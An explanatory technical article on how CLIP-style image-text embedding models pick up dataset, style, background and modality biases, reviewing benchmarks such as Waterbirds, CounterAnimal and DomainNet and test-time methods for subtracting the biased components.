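# Dataset and modality bias in image-text embedding models, and methods for removing it at test time

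## How image-text embedding models work and where bias can enter

An image-text embedding model turns images and texts into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, in one shared embedding space. The vector for a photograph of a dog should be close to the vector for "a photo of a dog" and further from those for sentences about other things. Such models let people search a picture collection by typing a query, and sort images into categories without labelled examples. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Newer models such as SigLIP follow a similar plan, but researchers still usually tested their methods on CLIP when Dong, Sheng and colleagues surveyed the field in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*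 (2025).

Besides what a picture shows, the vectors carry traces of its visual style, the surroundings in which an object usually appears, and whether the input was an image or text. These traces can cause the model to mislabel a picture or rank a search result too low. Retraining a large model to remove them takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have looked for test-time methods, which are corrections that a user applies to the trained model.

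### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of two neural networks that share no parameters. The image encoder maps a picture to a vector, the text encoder does the same for a sentence, and a final linear layer in each gives the two vectors the same number of dimensions. The model then divides each vector by its length, so every embedding has length one and the dot product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is the only score the model produces. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

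What brings the two encoders into agreement is contrastive training. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, N² numbers in all. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the N similarities of matched pairs relative to the rest. The loss is called InfoNCE and goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). With x_i for the embedding of image i and t_j for that of caption j, it has one half for each direction:

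$$L_{\text{image→text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

$$L_{\text{text→image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot t_i/\tau)}$$

The full loss is the average of the two. In the first half, each image is treated as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as possible answers, and the fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption. In the second half, each caption is the question and the images are the possible answers.

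The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose an image's own caption scores 0.30 and a single competing caption scores 0.25. The right caption gets a probability of 51% at τ = 1, 67% at τ = 0.07, and more than 99% at τ = 0.01. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting at 0.07 and falling to about 0.01, as Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) note in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. When they fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs and raised the temperature on a schedule from 0.01 to 0.70, its accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, was 15.5%, compared with 51.9% for the version that started at 0.01 and learned its temperature. On a test with ten categories, accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 80.2%.

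Bias can enter during training because the InfoNCE loss does not distinguish an image's subject from its other features. Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between an image and its caption, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If captions mention that a picture is a sketch or that a dog is on a beach, encoding these details helps match images with captions, so training favours it.

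The loss also does not depend on the absolute level of the similarities. Adding 0.2 to all N² similarities leaves both halves of the loss unchanged. A matched pair therefore has to be closer than the mismatched ones, but it need not be close. This allows a modality gap, which is a separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy.

### One score for classification and for search

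Zero-shot classification reuses the multiple-choice question from training. The user writes a class prompt for each category, typically "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and the text encoder turns it into an embedding t_c. The probability of class c for an image x is then

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(x\cdot t_c/\tau)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(x\cdot t_{c'}/\tau)}$$

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to the prompt for "dog", 0.26 to "wolf" and 0.21 to "cat". At τ = 0.01, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and less than 0.1%, so the label is "dog". A bias of just over 0.02 in favour of "wolf" would be enough to change the label.

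Retrieval uses only the ranking of the scores. For the query "a dog on a beach", three pictures might score 0.31, 0.27 and 0.18, and the search returns them in that order. The temperature doesn't affect the results, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

Classification compares one image with several texts, so anything the class prompts all share cancels out. Ordinary image search compares one text with several images, so anything the images all share also cancels out. When a search covers both images and texts, the candidates no longer share a modality, so the effect of modality on their scores does not cancel out.

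### Four terms for what goes wrong

Dataset bias refers to patterns that come from how a dataset was collected, which a model can exploit but which do not hold elsewhere. For example, if every mug in a training set came from a shop catalogue with white backgrounds, a model could do well on that set by associating mugs with white backgrounds, then fail to recognise a mug on a cluttered desk.

A domain is a visual style or source of images. *UMFC* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on images of the same 345 categories in six domains. CLIP labelled 83.0% of the photographs correctly and 14.2% of the quick line drawings. Some of this 69-point difference must come from the drawings themselves rather than from bias, since people may also fail to recognise a bear drawn in ten seconds.

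A spurious attribute is a feature that correlates with the class in some data but does not define it. A standard example is the background in bird photos. Waterbirds mostly appear against water backgrounds, but a duck in a field is still a waterbird.

Modality bias is a change in similarity scores caused by the type of input rather than its meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* that, for the text query "Mountain Fuji", CLIP ranked a picture of the mountain below the unrelated sentence "this is a great paper". This happens because two texts tend to score higher with each other than a text does with an image. Let g be the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding of the collection. For a query embedding q, the average image score minus the average text score is exactly q·g, which is typically negative for text queries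 to CLIP.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide the harm from a spurious attribute almost completely. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore divided the data into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group does worst, and the gap is what separates it from the average:

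$$\text{gap} = \text{average accuracy} - \min_{\text{groups}}\ \text{accuracy on the group}$$

The Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. Its smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model could get all 56 wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy on the training set. A network trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

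CLIP shows the same bias even though it wasn't trained on Waterbirds. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large version of CLIP, used zero-shot, averaged 84.4% accuracy but reached only 45.3% on the worst group. This 39-point gap is about as wide as the trained network's, and 45.3% is worse than guessing between the two classes. The association between birds and backgrounds must already have been in the model.

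Both measures have limits. Average accuracy depends on how common each group is in the test set, so averages from test sets with different mixes are not comparable. Worst-group accuracy avoids that problem, but it requires someone to choose an attribute and label it in the test images, so it does not measure bias from attributes that nobody thought of.

### A simplified additive picture

Much of the work on removing these biases rests, openly or not, on a simple idea about what an embedding contains:

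embedding ≈ modality part + domain part + spurious-attribute part + class part + remainder

*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) uses weighted sums of concept directions to show how a landbird over water gets the wrong label. In its example, "water" and "landbird" are directions at right angles, "land" is the opposite of "water", and "waterbird" is the opposite of "landbird". The image is 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird. The class prompts also include backgrounds. The waterbird prompt is 0.4 water + 0.6 waterbird, and the landbird prompt is 0.4 land + 0.6 landbird. The image's score is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 with the waterbird prompt and −0.10 with the landbird prompt, so the background causes it to be labeled a waterbird. Removing the water component from the image changes the scores to −0.18 and 0.18, and the image is correctly labeled a landbird.

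The error occurs only if the background shifts the image's embedding in a direction along which the class prompts also differ. Chuang and colleagues found such a difference when they compared class prompts with prompts describing the backgrounds. The landbird prompt had a similarity of 0.75 to land and 0.66 to water, while the waterbird prompt had 0.65 to land and 0.70 to water. A correction can therefore work on the image, the text or both.

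The standard way to estimate the part of an embedding that represents one value of a property, such as the color green, is to average all embeddings that share that value and subtract the overall mean. The other properties cancel out if they are evenly mixed. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) proved that these estimates give the closest additive approximation to a set of embeddings. They tested the method on Waterbirds by averaging the text embeddings of each bird's prompts over the different backgrounds, which raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 64.6% and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.0%.

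Most test-time methods estimate one part of the embedding and subtract it. Li and colleagues centre the embeddings by subtracting the mean image embedding from images and the mean text embedding from texts. Liang and colleagues sort unlabelled images into clusters, treat each cluster as a domain and subtract its mean. Chuang and colleagues, like Adila and colleagues, use words to find the direction of a spurious attribute, then remove it by projection. This replaces each embedding x with x − (x·v)v, where v is the attribute's direction, scaled to length one.

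The weakest point of such methods is their assumption that classes are evenly mixed. If nine out of ten pictures over water show waterbirds, the mean of the water pictures contains the water part and also, in the terms of the example above, four-fifths of the waterbird part. Subtracting that mean from an ordinary picture of a waterbird removes most of the class signal along with the background. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an even spread of classes within each cluster. They report that it still works when the assumption holds only loosely, but they built their test sets to be balanced, so the main results provide little evidence about unbalanced data.

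The sum is only an approximation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured how well it fits the image embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (a family trained on images alone), using datasets that systematically vary properties such as shape, colour and position. One vector per property value accounted for roughly 40 to 60% of the variation they measured, against 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The rest depends on combinations of values. Trager and colleagues give an example from text, where "green" means something slightly different in "green house" than in "green bike". Scaling every embedding to length one also disturbs the sum, because a larger background part leaves less length for the class part.

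More encouragingly, Uselis and colleagues found that directions belonging to different properties had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Subtracting the part for one property should therefore usually do limited damage to the part for another.

### What a test-time method has to work with

Corrections that look similar may need very different information. In the most restricted case, only a single unlabelled image is available. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) defines episodic test-time adaptation as adapting the model with the information in one test sample to improve the prediction for that sample. Dong and colleagues also use "episodic" for adapting to a batch of test images. A single embedding is a sum of unknown parts that averaging cannot separate, so the method needs something else, such as altered copies of the image or a mean computed beforehand.

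A method that has access to a batch or stream of unlabelled images can compute averages over them. Online adaptation uses what it learned from earlier test images on later ones, so its results can depend on the order of the images. Liang and colleagues tested the same formula on three distinct tasks, using a separate unlabelled set, the whole test set at once, and a stream. In each task, a method may change the model's parameters or leave them fixed. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) distinguishes training-based methods, which optimise some of the parameters on unlabelled test samples, from training-free methods, which skip this optimisation and run faster.

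The bias can be described in text, without images. Chuang and colleagues write prompts that name the unwanted attribute, while Adila and colleagues ask a language model to suggest likely spurious differences between the classes. Both approaches require the person or language model to identify the bias correctly, and the text embedding of "water background" must point in roughly the same direction as water in image embeddings. Adila and colleagues give an example where the estimated direction is slightly wrong, at 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird. Projection still corrects the landbird example, but it also reduces the landbird component from 0.30 to 0.22.

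A labelled reference set is the most useful kind. If each image is labelled with its class and attribute, a user can weight the groups equally before averaging, which directly corrects the imbalance between them, and can check whether the correction helped. Labelled sets are also the hardest to get, and methods described as label-free sometimes still use labels. The extension that Adila and colleagues call label-free adaptation trains without labels but uses a labelled validation set, which can be as small as 100 images.

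## How embeddings record the dataset and visual style of an image

Holiday photographs, shop catalogues and line drawings differ in subject, framing, colour and file quality, and a network can use any of these differences to guess where an image came from. Since 2011, researchers have measured how well networks do this. Accurate guesses show that the images contain information about their source, but not which differences the network used or whether those differences cause errors in other tasks.

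### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced the "Name That Dataset" test in 2011. They trained a simple classifier, a support vector machine, to predict which of 12 widely used datasets an image came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance on new images, but it did much better. According to *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022), they attributed most of the bias to the datasets' different goals, and found that some of it remained even when they isolated specific objects. They also found that a model trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

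In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test on three collections designed to be broad. YFCC has 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million image-text pairs from the internet, and DataComp has a billion pairs from an archive of web pages. After training on a million images from each, the network identified the source collection of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a machine-learning background, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

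Memorisation cannot explain the result, since the test images were new. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. With few enough training images, the network could memorise which image belonged to which set, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance. A network can also learn features that distinguish datasets without being trained on dataset labels. Using features from a network trained on ImageNet images without any labels, a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums, identified the right dataset 76.2% of the time.

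The test measures how easily a network can separate the datasets, not how much they differ in ways that matter. If every DataComp image had a black border one pixel wide, a network could recognise them perfectly even if their content matched that of the other two datasets. Liu and He's comparison of training sets is more informative about the consequences of dataset differences. They trained the same model separately on six datasets, and on each dataset the version trained on it had the lowest loss. The YFCC version had a loss of 1.76 on new YFCC images. On DataComp images its loss was 2.67, compared with 1.77 for the DataComp version.

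### Content or file quality

Liu and He degraded all the images to test whether the network was relying on trivial marks. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% with added noise, blur or altered colours, so they concluded that the network was using more than compression or colour artefacts.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these checks missed the most important mark, the original size of the image. The three datasets have different typical sizes, and resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on its original size. To test this, they gave trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures with no content. When the textures were originally 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, three networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were originally 640 × 640, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned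 about half to CC.

This is good evidence that the networks can use size. It says less about how much they rely on it when a picture has content. Shrinking every image to 112 × 112 before enlarging it to 224 × 224 lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%, but this also removes real detail, and the remaining accuracy is still twice chance. In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou kept only the detail that resizing destroys, and networks trained on these leftovers reached 88–89%. I would not read that as proof that content is irrelevant, because

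 the lost detail lies mostly along edges, so the leftovers still contain the outlines of objects. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had already reached 73.2% using outlines alone.

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose an alternative test that doesn't train on dataset labels. They embed the images with DINOv2, group the embeddings into three clusters, and match the clusters to datasets in the way that gives the highest accuracy. This accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 66.9% for a linear classifier on the same embeddings. They consider the lower number a better measure of how much the datasets differ in content.

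Clustering finds only the largest groupings in the data, so it can miss differences that the embeddings contain. In one of their own checks, the researchers mixed DataComp images with artificially sharpened enlargements of the same images. A linear classifier told the two apart 76.6% of the time, while clustering scored 50.0%, which is chance. They count this in favour of clustering because the content was the same, but clustering could miss a modest difference in content in the same way.

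Captions help avoid this problem because they contain no pixels. Zeng and colleagues had a model describe each image, then trained a text classifier on the descriptions. It identified the correct dataset 63.8% of the time from one-sentence descriptions and 66.1% from paragraph-length ones. Image quality may affect what a captioning model writes, but it is unlikely to explain most of this accuracy. The two teams also describe the datasets' content similarly, with many outdoor scenes in YFCC and many products and graphics on plain backgrounds in DataComp. The 84.7% therefore probably overstates the difference in content, and the 47.0% probably understates it.

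### Camera and compression traces in CLIP

Embeddings from image-text models such as CLIP can reveal how an image file was compressed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 image encoders without retraining them. A linear classifier using embeddings from the best image-text models could identify which of six JPEG compression settings an image had with more than 80% accuracy. Embeddings from encoders trained on images alone generally held less of this information. One likely reason is that their training crops and distorts the images, which teaches them to ignore such changes. When Ramos and colleagues added similar distortions to the training of an image-text model, its embeddings also held less information about compression.

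These traces can change search results. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, then used one photograph to search for the other. Some models found the match almost every time when the competing images came from a different type of camera than the query. When the competing images came from the same type of camera as the query, one of these models found the match less than 85% of the time.

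Traces of image compression in an embedding can also cause classification errors. Ramos and colleagues labelled each test image by its nearest neighbours in a labelled collection. For some models, accuracy dropped sharply when images of the wrong classes shared the test image's compression setting and images of the right class did not. Accuracy fell only slightly when the settings varied at random, because the traces then did not favour the wrong classes over the right one.

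### CLIP on six visual styles

Images differ much more in visual style than in compression. Liang and colleagues tested CLIP on DomainNet, which has 345 categories in six domains. CLIP scored 83.0% on photographs, 71.2% on clip art, 64.8% on sketches, 64.6% on paintings, 49.5% on infographics and 14.2% on quick drawings. When they plotted the image embeddings in two dimensions, the images grouped by style. They saw the same pattern in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on other data.

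Liang and colleagues conclude that the image encoder prioritizes style over category. The plot is weak evidence for that ranking, because groups will be easier to see with six styles than with 345 categories. But it does show that style has a large effect on an image's embedding.

This leads to wrong labels. CLIP labelled about 30% of the quick drawings "squiggle" or "line", although two categories out of 345 make up only 0.6% of a balanced test set. With paintings, it favoured "paintcan" and "paintbrush". These answers are reasonable in a sense, because a quick drawing does consist of lines. The class prompt is meant to match what the picture shows, but a word that describes how someone made the picture also raises the similarity score.

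Both encoders contribute to this error. Let d be the part of the image embedding that comes from the style. It changes the lead of class a over class b by

$$d\cdot t_a-d\cdot t_b$$

Style can change the label only if the image encoder records it and the class prompts differ along d, as with the backgrounds in bird photographs. Suppose that, without its style, a drawing of a bear would score 0.03 higher for "bear" than for "squiggle". If the style adds 0.02 to "bear" and 0.06 to "squiggle", then "squiggle" scores 0.01 higher and becomes the label.

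### Fine-tuning on ImageNet and transfer to 33 datasets

Training CLIP further on one dataset can make it worse on others. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small version of CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, including ImageNet's own test images. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet on a scale from 0 to 100 by averaging two measures. The first estimates how unusual the images are for a model calibrated on ImageNet. For the second, they added the dataset's class names to ImageNet's and measured how much probability CLIP gave to the names that ImageNet lacks.

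Fine-tuning tended to help less, or hurt more, as the distance increased (correlation −0.76). It lowered average accuracy across all 33 datasets from 51.1% to 47.0%.

| Dataset | Distance score | CLIP before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | CLIP-DCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 25.8 | 54.2% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.8 | 32.3% | 35.3% | 42.9% |
| Sketches of seven object types (PACS) | 63.7 | 83.3% | 75.9% | 88.3% |
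| Food photographs | 85.6 | 80.2% | 50.3% | 74.9% |
| Car photographs | 87.5 | 52.2% | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| Flower photographs | 90.3 | 60.1% | 30.8% | 53.2% |

However, the score measures visual style poorly. The three most distant datasets are ordinary photographs of flowers, cars and food, with finer categories than ImageNet's. A dataset that shares all of ImageNet's classes gets zero for the second part of the score, so it cannot score above 50 however strange its images look. The image part alone barely correlated with the change in accuracy (−0.10). The largest losses in the table look more like CLIP forgetting car models and flower species than a bias towards a style.

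Son and colleagues' remedy, CLIP-DCA, trains the model to recognise style but keep it out of the classification. It adds a second output layer to the image encoder. The training data include 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles, and a language model that can read images describes each style. Training matches the new layer's output to these descriptions and penalises correlation between it and the output used for classification. In Son and colleagues' tests, an older approach that tries to remove style from the whole encoder did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

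CLIP-DCA averaged about 55% over the 33 datasets, four points above the original CLIP. On the most distant datasets, it lost much less than ordinary fine-tuning but still scored below the original. Part of its advantage comes from training on an extra 595,000 captioned images. In runs that started from a deliberately weakened CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 43.6% without these images and 49.0% with them, while CLIP-DCA averaged 48.6% and 52.1%. The method itself therefore added three to five points when both used the same data.

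### Bias or missing knowledge

Low accuracy on an unfamiliar style can have two causes. The embedding may encode the class but encode the style more strongly, in which case subtracting the style can help. Or the model may never have learned to recognise the class in that style, so correcting the embedding can't recover it.

Quick drawings seem to suffer from both problems. Even if every drawing classified as "squiggle" or "line" went to its correct class, accuracy would reach only about 44%. Naming the style in the prompt raised accuracy from 14.2% to 17.8%, and subtracting an estimate of the style from the embeddings, as Liang and colleagues' method does, raised it to about 20%. Tuning the prompt on eight labelled quick drawings per category gave 29.1%, but accuracy on photographs fell to 48.4%. Prompt tuning changes only the class embeddings, so the image embeddings may hold more information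 than it can use. A much larger OpenCLIP model reached 79.2% on sketches but only 18.2% on quick drawings, so a larger model and more data did not solve the problem either.

To simulate a model that had never seen images like those in DomainNet, Son and colleagues trained CLIP to make its embeddings of them indistinguishable from those of random noise. Captioned images helped it keep its other abilities during this training. Accuracy on quick drawings fell from 12.1% to 0.3%. On the PACS sketches, which were not part of the training, it fell from 83.3% to 30.0%. But ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, which consists mainly of photographs, then raised accuracy on the PACS sketches to 71.1%. Photographs could hardly have taught the model to recognize sketches from scratch, so the procedure had probably hidden much of its knowledge of sketches without erasing it.

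In a cleaner test from 2024, cited by Son and colleagues, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP from scratch on natural images only. Its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images dropped to about the level of models trained on ImageNet alone. Much of CLIP's ability to handle drawings and paintings therefore seems to come from training on them, and a test-time method cannot add that training afterwards.

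## How backgrounds and co-occurring features become shortcuts

CLIP's low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds shows that the model can use a background as a shortcut to the label. Researchers disagree about how often it does this with ordinary photographs, because an animal in an unusual place is often also in an unusual pose or further from the camera, which could also make it harder to recognize.

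### How a background enters a class embedding

Captions rarely indicate which part of a picture they describe. If most pictures with the caption "duck" also show water, contrastive training moves the embedding of "duck" towards both. In the text-to-image half of the loss, each training step pushes the caption embedding t_i in the direction

$$x_i-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\,x_j$$

where p_j is the probability the model gives image j as the match for this caption. The first term is the matching picture, and the second is a weighted average of all pictures in the batch. Suppose 90% of duck pictures show water, and pictures with water make up 30% of the weighted average. On average, the step adds 0.9 of the water part and subtracts 0.3, so "duck" moves towards water. This pull disappears only if the weighted average contains as much water as the duck pictures do, for example because the batch has many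 other birds on water. A random batch of web images will contain few of them.

The image encoder contributes too, because it condenses the whole picture into one vector. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) compared the features at each position in a picture with a set of labels. CLIP's features matched the main object's label everywhere, so even the background around a bird was labeled "bird".

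Learning from captions does not seem to protect a model from such shortcuts. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue from theory that CLIP's training objective offers no more protection than ordinary training on labelled images. They found the same when they fine-tuned CLIP on data with artificial spurious features.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

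CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. The spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Like Waterbirds, CelebA has four groups, one for each combination of hair color and gender, such as blond men and dark-haired women.

Chuang and colleagues found that the prompts for hair colour lean towards a gender, much as those for birds lean towards a background. The table shows the cosine similarities:

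| Class prompt | Land | Water | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.75 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Waterbird | 0.65 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Dark hair | – | – | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Blond hair | – | – | 0.77 | 0.85 |

If image embeddings followed these text directions exactly, replacing land with water would shift the scores by 0.14 in favour of "waterbird" over "landbird", and replacing male with female would shift them by 0.13 in favour of "blond" over "dark". Despite these similar shifts, the two biases affect accuracy very differently. The large CLIP model ViT-L/14 reached 45.3% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds but 72.8% on the worst group of CelebA, where it averaged 87.6%. Its image embeddings may record backgrounds more strongly than gender, or separate hair colours more clearly than kinds of bird.

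The background affected recognition of both waterbirds and landbirds in a test by Ranasinghe and colleagues. Their baseline CLIP model recognised 80.2% of waterbirds on water but 48.1% on land, and 71.7% of landbirds on land but 38.8% on water. They also trained a modified model that uses the strongest response at any position in the image instead of a summary of the whole image. Its accuracy differed by only two to four percentage points between backgrounds. This supports the idea that a single summary vector mixes the bird with its surroundings, although the modified model also started from different pretrained encoders.

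The wording of the class prompts matters at least as much. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt for each bird species, took the best match, and counted that species as a waterbird or a landbird. This change alone raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy to 83.6%, from 45.3% with prompts that used "waterbird" and "landbird". Species names don't contain the word "water", and they also give the model more information about the bird's appearance, but the comparison does not show which of these helped more.

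The background still had some effect. When Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each bird using a correct outline and placed it on grey, worst-group accuracy rose 13 points to 96.7%. They also cropped and enlarged the bird, so some of the gain may come from its larger size.

Waterbirds isolates the background fairly well because its backgrounds were chosen separately from the birds. A waterbird on land should, on average, have the same pose and size as one on water, but the pictures are artificial. CelebA has real photographs, but the men and women in them may also differ in hairstyle, make-up or lighting, so a difference between its groups need not come from gender alone.

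### Animals in common and uncommon surroundings

Earlier tests mostly targeted the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a dataset of real photographs, to expose CLIP's own associations. It compares animals in common surroundings with the same kinds of animal in less common ones.

Wang and colleagues collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photographs and labelled the backgrounds by hand. A small CLIP model then labelled each photograph, choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. This left 45 kinds of animal, with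 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Over the whole dataset, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. That drop probably exaggerates the effect, because the same model's accuracy determined which photographs counted as easy or hard. Results from other models are more informative. Accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.3% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and by at least nine percentage points for all 21 CLIP models in the comparison.

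Larger models lost less. Among those trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs, a small model lost 20.0 points and the largest lost 10.6. Adding data of the same kind barely helped, as the small model had lost 20.9 points when trained on 400 million pairs. Selecting the data more carefully appeared to help more. ViT-L/14 lost 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B, but 9.4 when trained on a filtered version of DataComp.

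Models trained on ImageNet were less affected than CLIP models, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that earlier tests had overstated CLIP's robustness. But they deliberately chose photographs that one CLIP model got wrong, because they wanted to test CLIP's weaknesses. Such photographs are likely to be harder for other CLIP models than for models trained differently, so the test can't show which type of model is more robust in general.

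The table also suggests a more basic problem, which is that changing the background changes the bird's shape too. A vulture against the sky is probably flying, while one in a tree is perched.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

The background may explain only part of the drop. Rubinstein and colleagues tested its effect with OCCAM, a method that cuts out the object before classifying it and can also serve as a correction. When they placed the animals on grey, the gap between the easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points for ViT-L/14, but stayed almost unchanged for two other CLIP models, at about 10 and 6 points. They conclude that the hard photographs may be about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than the background.

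They also report that the gap for AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline of the object as extra input, fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence than the grey-background result for ViT-L/14, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background. The ViT-L/14 result suggests that the background accounts for at most 6.5 of the 15 points, and perhaps less, since cropping also enlarges animals that were small in the original photograph.

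Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the errors directly by dividing each picture into seven groups of similar patches and blocking each group in turn. They measured a group's importance by how much blocking it lowered the picture's similarity to the predicted label. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions overlapped mainly with the background. For the remaining errors, they asked the language model GPT-4o whether the predicted and correct categories look alike.

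On CounterAnimal, the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. Background errors therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the gap. About 60% of all errors were confusions between similar categories, such as jaguar and cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues also point to differences in viewpoint, size and pose, for example among the flamingos.

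This method probably underestimates the effect of the background. Suppose a photo of a jaguar scores almost the same for "jaguar" and "cheetah", and grass adds just enough to make "cheetah" score higher. Most of the similarity to "cheetah" still comes from the animal, so the method would count this as a confusion between similar categories, even though the model would have labeled the photo correctly without the grass. The two studies also used different CLIP models. Together, the studies suggest that the background explains between a tenth and a little under half of the drop on CounterAnimal.

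### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the causes, Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, which shows the same object under different conditions. They took 50 ImageNet images from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 more versions of each, for example with a smaller object, a new viewpoint or the image upside down.

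In COVAR, changing only the background lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original pictures. Some categories lost almost nothing, while others lost more than 50 points. This is better evidence of a background effect than CounterAnimal provides, as long as the editing left the objects intact. The supplement to the conference version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), reports that 41 people rated how well the edited pictures preserved the object, with an average score of 4.86 out of 5. However, COVAR includes combinations such as a great white shark in a living room, so the 23.8-point drop is weak evidence of how often CLIP mislabels everyday photographs.

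Smaller objects and new viewpoints both lower accuracy, but only smaller objects raise the share of errors driven by the background. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 correctly labelled 56.5% of the pictures with new backgrounds. This fell to 28.3% when the object was also smaller, and to 26.7% when the viewpoint changed. The share of errors driven by the background rose from 17.1% to 30.1% with smaller objects, but stayed at about 17% with new viewpoints. A small object probably contributes less to the image embedding, so the background has more influence, while an unfamiliar viewpoint makes the object itself harder to recognise.

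The supplement also lists the labels CLIP gave most often for each background. Railway tracks produced "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", while deserts produced "Arabian camel". Many of these labels are weak evidence of a shortcut, because camels and locomotives were among the 33 objects and some of the answers must have been correct. Bullet trains and freight cars were not among them, so those labels were errors. In one example, CLIP labelled an elephant correctly until the researchers made it smaller, and then called it a freight car because of the tracks behind it. The researchers suggest that tracks and trains often occurred together in CLIP's training data, which is plausible, but they did not check the data.

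Newer models have not solved the problem. Four versions of SigLIP 2 mostly made fewer errors on the new backgrounds than OpenAI's original CLIP models, but the background caused a larger share of their errors, 20% to 36% compared with 14% to 17% for the OpenAI models.

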